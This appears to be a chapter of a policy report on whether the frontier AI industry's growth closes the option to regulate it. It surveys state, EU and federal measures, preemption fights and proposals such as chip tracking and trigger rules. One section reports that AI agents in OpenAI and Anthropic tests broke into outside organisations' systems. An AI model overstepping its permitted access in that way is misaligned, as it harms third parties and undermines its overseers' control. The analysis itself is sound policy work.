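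## What has happened to rules for frontier AI

If the industry's growth were closing the option to regulate frontier developers, laws on them should have become rarer or weaker since 2023, when the companies were small. The record up to early December 2026 is mixed. American states have passed more laws as the industry has grown, and Europe's duties for the largest models are in force. But legislators and governors removed the strictest duties from several of these measures, and Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models.

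### California's two attempts

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's bill on AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut such a model down and to hire an independent auditor every year. It would also have barred them from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing $500 million of damage.

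Legislators had already weakened the bill by then. They had dropped a planned state agency and criminal penalties for false statements, and limited the attorney general's power to sue before any harm occurred. Several of these changes followed suggestions from Anthropic. OpenAI, Google and Meta still opposed the bill, while Elon Musk supported it. The AI Now Institute accuses Anthropic of wavering because the company first opposed the bill and later told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, but that it was not certain.

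Eight Democratic members of Congress warned Newsom about the effect on California's "innovation economy", and he vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He objected that it covered only the most expensive models, when small specialised ones could be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a risky setting. The institute attributes the veto to immense pressure. Both explanations may be true, but the pressure came mostly from an older industry. Google and Meta had been lobbying for well over a decade, while Anthropic was still small. So frontier AI may never have had an early period in which a strict rule was easy to pass.

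A year after the veto, Newsom signed SB 53, also written by Wiener. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The law protects whistleblowers and allows fines of up to $1 million per violation. It doesn't forbid anyone to release a dangerous model. A July 2025 draft would have required independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote.

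Anthropic endorsed SB 53. OpenAI asked Newsom to treat companies that complied with federal or European arrangements as complying with California's rules, and technology trade groups opposed the bill. SB 53 had the advantage of drawing on a report by experts whom Newsom had appointed after vetoing SB 1047. The industry was much richer when California passed this weaker law than when the stronger SB 1047 failed.

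An early draft of another California bill, SB 813, offered developers protection from lawsuits if private bodies approved by the state certified their models as safe. The AI Now Institute describes this as letting companies certify their own models. That is a hostile description, since companies would not have issued the certificates themselves, but they would have chosen among certifiers that wanted their business. An injured person could also have lost a claim under existing law. Legislators were still working on the bill in 2026.

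### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. Like SB 1047, it would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with language based on SB 53. The changes removed the ban on release and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.

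New York kept a few stricter provisions. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee developers, who must report incidents within 72 hours. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the final version, which takes effect in January 2027.

Illinois reversed part of this trend with SB 315, which includes the independent audits that California had dropped. An auditor can discover that a company isn't following its own framework, whereas under a disclosure law this mostly comes out only if the company or a whistleblower reveals it. Audits also appeared in federal bills in 2026. Duties became weaker between 2024 and 2025 and somewhat stronger in 2026, although the industry grew throughout.

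Colorado shows that an early rule may not last. In 2024 it passed a broad law on AI systems that make important decisions about people, such as whether to hire them. xAI and the US Justice Department sued over it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement in May 2026, before any court had ruled on the suits. The new law relies mainly on notices, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a campaign group, said the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements. In the two-period example, acting early is worthwhile only if the rule is likely enough to survive, and Colorado's original law was replaced in less than two years.

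### Europe's delay

The European Union's AI Act became law in 2024. Since August 2025, companies whose general-purpose models pose a "systemic risk" have had to evaluate them, reduce the risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes such a risk when training uses more than 10^25 computing operations. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine companies up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

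While the Act was being negotiated in late 2023, France, Germany and Italy argued that these models should be governed only by codes of conduct that companies wrote themselves. The final law made the duties binding and offered a code of practice as one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

In 2026 the EU postponed the AI Act's duties for "high-risk" uses, such as AI in hiring, credit decisions and medical devices. Most were due to apply from August 2026 but will now apply from December 2027, or August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Urs Gasser, in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate, or Not Regulate, AI*, report that commentators saw American pressure behind the Commission's original plan to revise the Act. The technical standards that companies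 needed in order to comply were also late.

The EU kept the duties on frontier developers' models in force, which suggests that those developers' influence was not the main cause of the delay. The delay mostly helps the much larger number of businesses that build or use AI for particular purposes, many of them European. But the Commission has had little time to enforce the rules for the largest models, so nobody knows yet how strictly it will do so.

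| Measure | Strictest duty proposed | What happened to that duty |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor vetoed the whole bill |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Independent audits from 2030 | Legislators removed it and passed the rest |
| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | No release of models with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Governor obtained its removal and signed the rest |
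| SB 315, Illinois, 2026 | Independent audits | Kept |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Evaluate the largest models and reduce systemic risks | In force since August 2025 |

A handful of measures in different places can't show how quickly the option to regulate is lost, but they are evidence against the simple view that every year of industry growth makes a law less likely. The one duty that no American state has managed to put into force is a ban on releasing a model that the developer can't show to be reasonably safe.

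### Why preemption matters most

A developer usually sells the same model across the whole country, so a strict rule in one large state can change what everyone gets. As long as one such state can act, the public still has some option to regulate. A federal law that bars state rules without replacing them would remove that option in every state at once.

Suppose ten states could each regulate frontier developers, and each had a closing rate of 10 percent a year. If the states lost the option independently, the chance that all ten had lost it after ten years would be about 1 percent. If instead a single federal law would close the option for all of them, also at a rate of 10 percent a year, the chance would be 63 percent. The true gap is smaller, because the same companies lobby in every state and only a few states are large enough to matter. But it explains why a company that expects to face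 many state bills would rather seek a single federal law that closes the option in every state.

Preemption would also leave Congress with less evidence. Congress used flights within California, which federal rules didn't cover, to learn what airline deregulation might do. If Illinois requires audits and New York doesn't, legislators can compare the results.

The case for one national rulebook is still serious. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, pointed to online safety laws that require companies to check users' ages while restricting the personal data needed to do so. He argued that conflicting rules hurt small businesses most. His organisation estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035,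 nearly all of it extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that the figure rests on the group's own assumptions.

This argument applies better to general AI laws than to frontier safety laws. By the trade group's count, state legislators introduced 1,134 AI bills in 2025 and passed 131. A small company could struggle to follow even the ones that applied to it. But the frontier safety laws in California and New York put their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in revenue, which can afford to file a report in each state.

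### The attempts to preempt

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. The Senate removed the moratorium on 1 July by 99 votes to 1. That margin overstates the opposition to preempting state laws, because senators who supported preemption voted with the majority once a compromise had collapsed. Marsha Blackburn, the Republican who led the effort to remove the moratorium, published her own proposal in March 2026. According to Mondaq's *Congress Takes Aim At AI*, her proposal would override state laws only where they conflicted with it.

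President Trump then tried to act without Congress. In Executive Order 14365 of December 2025, he told the attorney general to set up a task force to sue states over their AI laws, and made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission asked for comments on a policy statement arguing that federal law already overrides laws such as Colorado's where the two conflict. EPIC replied that neither the president nor the agency has the power to preempt state law. Such an order can still discourage states from regulating AI if they fear a lawsuit or need the money, even if they would win in court.

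Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes a June 2026 draft by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies develop AI, but states could still have regulated how people use it. In return, large developers would have needed an independent audit every six months, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. Both the audit requirement and the broadest limits on states would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed them.

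House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). A safety group quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) said the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The expiry date is only a limited safeguard, because Congress included one in its 1965 ban on other cigarette warnings and then made the ban permanent. Here the more likely danger might have been that Congress would renew the freeze and let the audits lapse.

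Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, on 23 July. It would still stop states from imposing new duties on developers concerning risk disclosure, independent audits and incident reports, which are the core of the state frontier laws. In November Trahan published an outline that would turn this clause into a floor, so that it would override only weaker state laws. Obernolte had not agreed to her changes by 1 December, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

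| Date | Attempt | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Ten-year moratorium in the budget bill | Removed by the Senate, 99 to 1 |
| December 2025 | Executive Order 14365 | In force, but cannot itself cancel a state law |
| June 2026 | Three-year freeze on state rules for AI development | Replaced by the FRONTIER Act |
| July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission policy statement | Proposed |
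| July 2026 | FRONTIER Act, barring state duties in three areas | Trahan is rewriting it to protect stricter state laws |

In Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress's Hands* (2026), Andy Jung of the think tank TechFreedom says that preempting state laws gets harder the longer Congress waits, because states keep passing different ones. Each law gives its sponsors and the agency that enforces it something to defend. The companies' chance to escape state regulation may therefore also shrink over time. Vedomosti's *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) reports that Obernolte still hopes the House will approve the summer's bill before the new Congress, with its Democratic majorities, meets on 3 January.

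### A test of reopening

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of hacking ability, the company's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. Later that month Anthropic disclosed that its own models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. These break-ins gave Congress the kind of event that has sometimes made new laws possible in other industries.

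Two bills followed within days of OpenAI's disclosure. The sponsors of one, the FRONTIER Act, had been preparing it since before the intrusion. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) notes that it would let the commerce secretary suspend a model's development or use if there were "an imminent catastrophic risk". That power is stronger than any in the state laws. The other bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, by the Democrat Ted Lieu and the Republican Nathaniel Moran, would require companies to keep the ability to shut their systems down and would let the Department of Homeland Security order them to do so. Companies that defied an emergency order would face penalties of up to $20 million a day.

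The Kill Switch Act might not have covered the incident that preceded it. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill applies to systems that companies offer to others and to incidents outside structured testing. The Hugging Face intrusion began inside a test and involved an unreleased model. Romano's complaint about laws that don't fit the crises that prompted them would apply here, although legislators could fix the definition before passing the bill.

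Developers also asked for rules. OpenAI called in September for mandatory national regulation, and three days later Anthropic's Dario Amodei published an essay urging the industry and governments to slow the pace of frontier development. These appeals deserve some credit, since the companies would bear the costs. But a national law could replace the state laws, so a developer can sincerely want mandatory rules and still prefer that Congress write them.

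The government responded with a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, signed on 29 September. It commits the companies to internal controls, outside auditors and oversight by a board committee. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president praised the choice to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. An executive order signed the same day directed agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" and placed no duties on companies.

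Officials and companies met again on 3 December to set dates. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim to hold the board committee's first meeting by 31 January. No law penalises a company that misses either date.

By then Congress had passed none of the safety bills, although the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) had announced a joint appeal by members of both parties in September. Congress did pass a bill that helps the industry build. It speeds up approval of projects on federal land, including data centres, and the House passed it by 249 to 176 on 1 December, as KUNC's *Bipartisan BAAJA energy bill passes; heads to Trump's desk* (2026) reports. The Senate had already approved it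 by 62 to 33. General deadlock therefore can't fully explain the lack of a safety law. But this comparison overstates the industry's influence, because the bill also speeds up renewable energy and oil and gas projects, and Congress had been arguing about permits for years.

Five months is also too short to conclude that the intrusions changed nothing. Congress acted three months after the thalidomide story broke, when a bill was already well advanced, but took 17 months to act after the Exxon Valdez spill. Stolen access to a company's servers is harder to picture than an injured child or a beach covered in oil. In November, House members from both parties started an AI safety caucus, which plans to examine incidents as they happen and tell Congress what caused them. Democrats will have 56 Senate seats from January, four short of the 60 needed to end debate, and Trump can veto what Congress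 passes.

Even without lobbying, the new majority has reasons to move slowly. Lau and colleagues mention reports that incoming committee leaders are resisting a special panel on AI because it would take work away from their own committees. At the panel discussion Keith describes, a Utah Republican, a privacy campaigner and Schruers all doubted that Congress would enact a comprehensive law within a year.

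### Voluntary frameworks as drafts and as substitutes

Anthropic published a safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind soon did the same. These documents describe which dangerous abilities a company tests for and what it will do if a model has them. SB 53 later required such a framework, and the June federal draft used the same name for it. Because the largest developers already had frameworks, the cost of the requirement was easy to estimate and it was hard to argue that compliance was impossible.

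The same documents can give officials a reason to wait. The AI Now Institute argues that most safety efforts before 2025 were voluntary and industry-led, and that companies used them to persuade governments to regulate on the industry's terms. Tran and colleagues cite work by Yew and Judge, who show how technical claims about AI safety can steer oversight towards voluntary standards that favour AI firms. The vice president's remarks about the accord fit that pattern. It is much harder to show that Congress would have passed a law without the accord, since it hadn't passed one in the three years before.

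Anthropic's framework originally committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 the company removed that pledge, and under the new version it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The change is easy to defend commercially, because if one company paused, a less careful one might take the market, but it also removed the promise when keeping it would hurt the company most.

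SB 53 was already in force by then, but it didn't prevent the change. The law requires a developer to follow its published framework, but the developer can rewrite the framework as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Turning a company's promise into law this way makes the company more open while still letting it decide how demanding the promise is. To hold developers to a fixed standard, the legislature would have to write that standard into the statute.

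The accord could still help legislators write a later law. Schruers says that legislators must first decide what an AI audit should measure, and Doug Fiefia, the Utah legislator on the same panel, worries about companies choosing and paying their own auditors. If the auditors hired under the accord publish their methods, Congress can adopt or reject them. Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) says that voluntary commitments can gradually shape what people expect of a reasonable company, even one that didn't sign. That could make it easier to sue a developer for negligence without a new statute.

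### Explanations other than entrenchment

The change of administration in January 2025 explains much of the federal record. President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers to report their largest training runs and safety test results to the government. This was the main binding federal duty on frontier developers until President Trump revoked the order on his first day in office. The industry's growth had little to do with the revocation, and a future election could bring the duty back.

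The administration also opposed regulation at the state level. Fiefia, a Republican, proposed a Utah law in 2026 that would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill passed a House committee without dissent. The White House then wrote to the Utah Senate's majority leader that it was "categorically opposed", and the bill failed in the Senate. In June Fiefia beat a sitting senator in a primary with 69.5 percent of the vote. Republican voters evidently didn't punish him for the bill, though they may have had other reasons to choose him. Connecticut's Democratic governor signed a broad AI law in 2026 even though the trade group had asked him to veto it.

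But SB 1047, the strictest early bill, failed in a state run by Democrats before Trump was elected, so his administration can't explain its failure. Companies may also have influenced the administration's views, in which case the change of government was partly a way for them to exercise power rather than a separate cause.

Competition with China explains less than officials' speeches suggest. Lau and colleagues report that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, although none had shipped by then. An administration whose overriding aim was to keep ahead of China would have been reluctant to sell it advanced chips. After a scandal at Nvidia in November, leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip export limits to the annual defence bill. Rivalry with China thus makes some rules more likely, chiefly limits on what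 American companies sell abroad, but it also gives opponents an argument against rules on what those companies build at home.

The content of the laws best fits the explanation that lawmakers really were unsure what to require. A legislature that can't yet define a safe model can still ask developers to explain their precautions and report accidents, as California and New York did. Mayer-Schönberger and Gasser recall that early railway authorities feared passengers would suffocate above 20 miles an hour but neglected the risk of exploding boilers. They reject the idea that governments have only one chance to regulate AI, since rules can change as people learn. But they concede that institutions tend to keep rules long after the evidence has changed.

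The bills now before Congress range from requiring incident reports to banning the release of superintelligent systems, so legislators clearly disagree about what is needed. Some requirements are getting stricter as evidence arrives, as would be expected if uncertainty had been holding them back. For example, Trahan's revised bill would require more incident reporting, and audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build their successors. But uncertainty doesn't explain the campaign for preemption, because a government that is unsure which rules work has good reason to let several states try different ones.

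Supporters of regulation may have contributed to the problem. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, argued that they used their first chance to regulate too soon, before the dangers were visible. He said SB 1047 had united opponents who would be ready to fight later rules, and warnings that didn't come true had made later ones less believable. He thought building expert bodies such as the US AI Safety Institute would have been a better use of the time. He was right that organised opposition would grow, but California passed SB 53 within ten months of his article. He also accepted that his argument is weaker if severe risks could appear without smaller warnings first.

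Fiefia plans to reintroduce his Utah bill in 2027, after the intrusions of 2026 and with a much larger industry. Because the state and president will be the same, the two attempts will be a more controlled comparison than most.

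## Ways to keep the option to regulate

A government that wants to wait without losing the option to regulate can try to lower the closing rate, learn sooner, or make reopening more likely. Suppose the option closes at 10 percent a year and officials need ten years to find out whether a technology is harmful. They then have a 37 percent chance of still being able to regulate when they find out. That is below the 42 percent needed to justify waiting in the two-period example with a harm probability of 0.4. Halving either the closing rate or the learning time raises the chance to 61 percent. Learning sooner also reduces the damage done during the wait, so it is the better choice if both cost the same.

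### Giving an agency authority early

Callander proposes that Congress give an agency authority over AI before the industry becomes strong. An industry that later wanted to remove that authority would usually need 60 votes in the Senate, much more support than it needs to block a new law. Congress could create a new agency or choose an existing one, but Callander wants the choice to be explicit, because otherwise companies and activists go to whichever agency is friendliest to them. The choice would also determine who judges the evidence, and engineers, lawyers and economists are likely to see the same risk differently.

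Giving an agency authority early worked for e-cigarettes, which the FDA could restrict under a law that Congress had passed when the industry was tiny. It worked less well in finance. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission lost its power over swaps soon after asking whether it should use that power. In 2025 Congress cut the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's funding cap through a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority in the Senate. The Senate's 60-vote threshold for most bills therefore protects an agency's legal authority better than its funding or staff.

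However, the industry may capture the agency. Callander thinks a new agency that deals only with AI would make capture less likely, but this is doubtful. The Civil Aeronautics Board dealt with a single industry and went decades without admitting a new trunk airline. An agency that oversees several industries hears from more sides, though it may also neglect AI.

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, also worries about other lobbies. Doctors, lawyers, teachers and media companies stand to lose business to AI, and a central regulator would give them one place to ask for protection. They might, for example, ask for a rule requiring a licensed professional to review an AI system's advice. Ball thinks elected legislators should settle such conflicts openly. Congress could address much of this objection by limiting the regulator's authority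 to catastrophic risks, because the regulator would then have little to offer these groups.

### Separating money from popularity

Callander also proposes letting AI companies grow but stopping any one of them from combining all the sources of political strength. Regulators could keep the companies with the most money separate from those with many employees and a product the public likes. How the industry divides would also depend on whether rules apply to the underlying models or to the applications built on them.

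Frontier developers already have few employees for their wealth, so some of this separation exists without any rule. Preserving it would mean restricting mergers and possibly keeping model developers out of other businesses. The Glass-Steagall Act imposed a similar separation on banks, and its main restrictions lasted 66 years. But breaking up companies or limiting what they may own is a heavy intervention, and a government strong enough to do it may not need the separation to keep its option to regulate.

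Another problem is that legally separate companies can still share political interests. Google, Amazon and Microsoft would have an interest in Anthropic's growth even if they owned none of it, because it has committed to spending huge sums with them. Callander could reply that the industry only has to be divided on some questions. The dispute between banks and crypto companies over stablecoin rewards shows how much even a narrow disagreement can slow a bill down.

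### Keeping AI chips easy to find

Barnett's proposals deal mostly with technical ways of losing the option to regulate. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model, and it is nearly impossible to prove that a developer has deleted every copy. He therefore wants governments to be able to stop dangerous training before it starts, which requires knowing where the chips are.

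He recommends that governments:

- find existing stockpiles and enforce export controls against smuggling;
- require new chips to report their location in order to work;
- discourage direct sales to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centres instead;
- use controls on manufacturing equipment to keep chip production in a few places;
- pay for research on devices that can tell training apart from ordinary use;
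- require developers to report their models' capabilities, serious incidents and hardware.

These measures would preserve the option to regulate only for a limited time. Barnett cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given capability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. A training run that takes 100,000 chips today would take about 400 after five years at the low estimate, or fewer than 30 after two years at the high one. Governments tracking large clusters would then miss the run unless they had also restricted research into better methods.

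Ball objects mainly to monitoring inside the chip. He regards it as a security hole that the government would force on the whole industry, and points out that Chinese hackers got into American telephone networks partly through access built for police wiretaps. He also thinks chip controls tend to spread. American export rules began with a narrow range of products for China, and within about two years the government was trying to regulate advanced chips worldwide. Such controls also give China more reason to build its own chip industry, which would end the concentration Barnett wants to preserve.

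A chip that reports only its location reveals much less than one that reports what it is computing, so the security objection is weaker against the first step than against later ones. Barnett accepts that the more ambitious devices are still prototypes. His plan could also make Google, Amazon and Microsoft harder to regulate, because steering buyers towards large data centres would bring more business to these companies, which already lobby effectively.

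### Experiments and temporary bans

Wansley wants agencies to have two new powers, to organise experiments with a risky technology and to restrict its use elsewhere in the meantime. An agency would first have to show that the technology plausibly creates a significant risk. A risk counts as plausible if the feared harm is consistent with existing science, even if no study has found that harm. The feared harms of fluoride in drinking water would fail this test, because extensive research contradicts them.

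The agency would then assign people or places at random to use the technology or go without it. Other groups could use it with different safeguards, so the agency would learn whether it needs a rule and which rule works. Courts would check that the restrictions were limited in time and scope. When the experiments ended, the agency would have to start making a normal rule or lift the ban.

A ban keeps the industry from gaining money and organisation. Wansley adds that investors could still back the companies, but they would be betting that the technology is safe, not that the companies can escape regulation. Agencies could often use a milder measure, such as banning sales to children or letting the industry continue under close observation.

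Each figure in the table is the chance that a government that starts with the option to regulate still has it when it learns the answer. The figures are based on the earlier assumption that the closing rate starts at 2 percent and doubles every two years. The other assumptions are that experiments take three years, watching the market takes ten, and a ban stops the closing rate from rising.

| Industry's age at the start | Watching the market | Experiments only | Experiments with a ban |
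|---|---|---|---|
| New | 17% | 90% | 94% |
| Six years | Under 1% | 43% | 62% |

For a new industry, the experiments provide nearly all of the benefit. The ban makes a larger difference once the industry is six years old, but by then it would be much harder to impose. A government that can't pass a ban should still try to run the experiments, though people might get the technology elsewhere, which would spoil the comparison.

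The best precedent is the FDA's requirement that companies test a new drug in trials before selling it. Few other agencies use randomised experiments. Established companies might support a ban to keep out new competitors, but Wansley expects them to prefer buying the newcomers and sharing in a larger market, as tobacco companies did with e-cigarettes. But railways responded to trucks by supporting limits on how much trucks could carry, so his prediction won't hold for every industry.

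Wansley doubts that his method suits catastrophic risks, because randomised experiments with them may be impossible or unethical. It also works poorly where harm takes decades to appear, because a ban meant to be temporary would have to last until the results came in. Frontier AI may have both problems. Developers can test models in isolated systems, but the Hugging Face intrusion began inside such a test. Experiments could still answer narrower questions, such as which safeguards stop users from getting dangerous help.

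### Building the capacity to regulate

In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) want governments to avoid heavy rules for now but spend a lot on being ready to regulate. They assume that AI as important as the industrial revolution could arrive within ten years, that nobody knows what it will be like, that its military uses will eventually require some government control, and that building the necessary institutions takes years. If so, they argue, almost any amount of public money is worth spending on preparation, even if most of it is wasted.

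Winter and Bullock would start by having developers publish what they safely can and report more sensitive matters privately to an agency. Independent auditors would later check the developers' claims. Governments would test models themselves, set security standards for laboratories and hire many more experts. The British government gives its AI Security Institute about ten times as much money as its American counterpart receives. Winter and Bullock also suggest a reserve of private experts whom officials could call on in an emergency.

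Critics fear that an agency with new powers will look for reasons to use them. Winter and Bullock reply that reporting duties and better staff are hard to abuse, and that elected officials can supervise the agency. They leave out broader emergency powers because a government could use those against its opponents. Bullock (2026) adds that companies may benefit too, because a well-informed government could respond more precisely if the public suddenly demanded regulation.

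Capacity may not preserve the option to regulate when political support is missing. Brooksley Born had expert staff, legal authority and evidence of losses, but she couldn't stop Congress from taking her agency's power away. In the two-period example, suppose officials learn so quickly that no damage happens while they wait, but for political reasons they have only a 30 percent chance of passing the rule. Waiting is then worth 16.8, still less than the 20 from acting now.

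Capacity also needs political support. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed a rule requiring regular reports from developers of the most advanced models. Winter and Bullock describe the burden as roughly one email every few months from each of about five companies, and none of those companies objected to the basic idea. The government abandoned the rule anyway after President Trump took office and revoked the executive order behind it.

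Winter and Bullock defend their programme partly as politically realistic. In April 2026 they thought a moratorium on building data centres had no real chance of becoming law soon. They were mainly comparing national policies, but in November voters in several places approved local bans. Political feasibility can change within months, which is a good reason to prepare stronger rules as well as modest ones.

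### Being ready when the option returns

Preparation is more useful to a government that has lost the option to regulate and may regain it. Senator Kefauver had a drug bill ready when the thalidomide story broke, so Congress could act within three months. A government whose staff have already drafted rules and tested models could act as quickly after an AI accident.

Whistleblowers can help bring about such a moment, as a former paralegal did by leaking files from the tobacco company Brown & Williamson. California's SB 53 protects only some employees who report catastrophic risks, mainly those whose job is to assess or manage those risks. A bill from Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, would protect anyone at an AI company who told the government about a substantial and specific danger, even if the company had broken no law. Railway workers already have similar protection. The bill might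 encourage some frivolous lawsuits or leaks of trade secrets, but limiting protection to reports made to a designated agency would reduce the risk of leaks.

Leaving state laws in place is another way to keep the option to regulate. Winter and Bullock want Congress to override these laws only where it has already decided what the national rule should be. They note that Congress passed just 27 laws in 2023, so it would be unlikely to reverse a broad ban on state rules or replace those rules with national ones. The drawback is that companies may face conflicting state laws for years while Congress decides.

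### Triggers and expiry dates

A legislature can also pass a rule now that takes effect only once a set condition is met, such as a model reaching a stated capability or a company reaching a stated size. Opposition may be weaker while the duty seems remote. Once the rule is law, the industry has to win a repeal, which is usually harder than blocking a bill. If the trigger is size, the duty also begins as the company becomes powerful, without a new vote.

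The trigger is hard to choose. SB 1047 set a $100 million threshold for training costs. Within months of its veto, the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base model whose final training run apparently cost less than $6 million. Winter and Bullock would let an agency update such definitions. Ball thinks rules should cover companies instead of models, because developers change their models almost weekly and thresholds based on training missed the first models designed to reason at length.

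Capability triggers are even harder to write. Barnett warns that nobody knows which capabilities mark the point of no return or how to measure them reliably, so a government might discover the right threshold only after a model had passed it. He would set the trigger early and accept some false alarms. Companies would also have the most reason to seek repeal just before a trigger took effect. Anthropic's promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind was a voluntary trigger, and the company removed it as its models became more capable. Legislators would at least have to repeal a statutory trigger in public.

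Expiry dates address the opposite danger, a mistaken rule that nobody can remove. Suppose that in the two-period example, 20 of the rule's cost of 60 comes from setting it up and 40 from keeping it. A permanent rule is worth 20 on average. A rule that lapses once officials have learned whether the technology is harmful is worth 44, provided Congress is certain to renew it if the technology is harmful, because society saves the 40 whenever the technology turns out to be harmless.

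But Congress might not renew the rule when it expires, and the need for renewal gives a stronger industry a second chance to defeat it. The rule with an expiry date is better than the permanent one only if the probability that Congress would renew it in the harmful case is above 0.57. If renewing it is as hard as passing a new rule, the expiry date removes the protection that status quo bias gives an early rule, and waiting is better still.

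Congress can let a temporary regulation lapse, as it did with the ten-year ban on many semi-automatic weapons that it passed in 1994. Expiry can also hurt an industry. Technology companies lost out when the higher limit on skilled-worker visas ran out at the end of September 2003. In both cases, the side that wanted the law to lapse only had to prevent a vote.

Legislators can keep some of the benefit of an expiry date by requiring a review but leaving the rule in force unless they vote to end it. They can also set different durations for different duties. Reporting requirements cost little and produce the evidence needed for the review, so there is a good case for making them permanent even if a ban or licensing scheme expires.

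### The case against early authority

Some critics think any authority created early is likely to do more harm than good. Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, describes in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) a cycle in which people admire a new technology, come to fear it and then pass bad laws about it. He finds this pattern in reactions to inventions from the printing press to video games. He argues that large companies help write the new rules, the rules lock in early designs, and agencies are too slow to correct them. He would rely mostly on the general law of contracts, fraud, crime and injury, and let judges adapt it case by case.

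This approach helps keep options open because courts can hear a lawsuit without a new legislative majority, however large the industry has become. Legislators can remove that power by granting an industry immunity, as Section 230 partly did for online platforms. So someone who shares Dickinson's view should oppose immunity as firmly as they oppose early regulation.

General law is much weaker against delayed or enormous harms. Wansley points out that a company may be bankrupt before its victims can sue, and that insurers avoid risks they can't estimate. Courts may also excuse a company for harm it couldn't have foreseen. Smokers sued for about forty years with almost no success.

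Ball shares Dickinson's distrust of regulators but doesn't want courts to set the standards for frontier AI either. Judges and juries would decide technical questions in whatever order lawsuits arrived. He compares AI to electricity and telephones, whose suppliers generally aren't liable when a customer uses them to commit a crime.

Ball proposes that a public commission license several private regulators, which would compete for developers' business. A developer could choose one, meet its standards and accept a yearly audit. In return, people harmed by someone else's misuse of the developer's models could no longer sue the developer, unless it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. If a private regulator was negligent, the commission could cancel its licence, and all its clients would lose their protection. Ball expects this threat to keep developers away from lax regulators.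 He also thinks private bodies would adopt new technology faster than government agencies and raise money more easily.

A commission might hesitate to cancel a private regulator's licence if most large developers had chosen that regulator, because cancelling it would expose them all to lawsuits at once. Governments hesitate to let large banks fail for a similar reason. Protecting developers from lawsuits would also block some of the suits that can make regulation possible again, as they did for tobacco, although people could still sue when a developer's own use of a model caused the harm.

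Ball's system still needs capable officials to license and supervise the private regulators, so Winter and Bullock regard it as compatible with their own. They doubt that private standards alone are enough, because a private body can't force a reckless company to join. Under Ball's plan, such a company could stay out and accept the ordinary risk of being sued, which is a weak deterrent if the harm it might cause far exceeds its assets.
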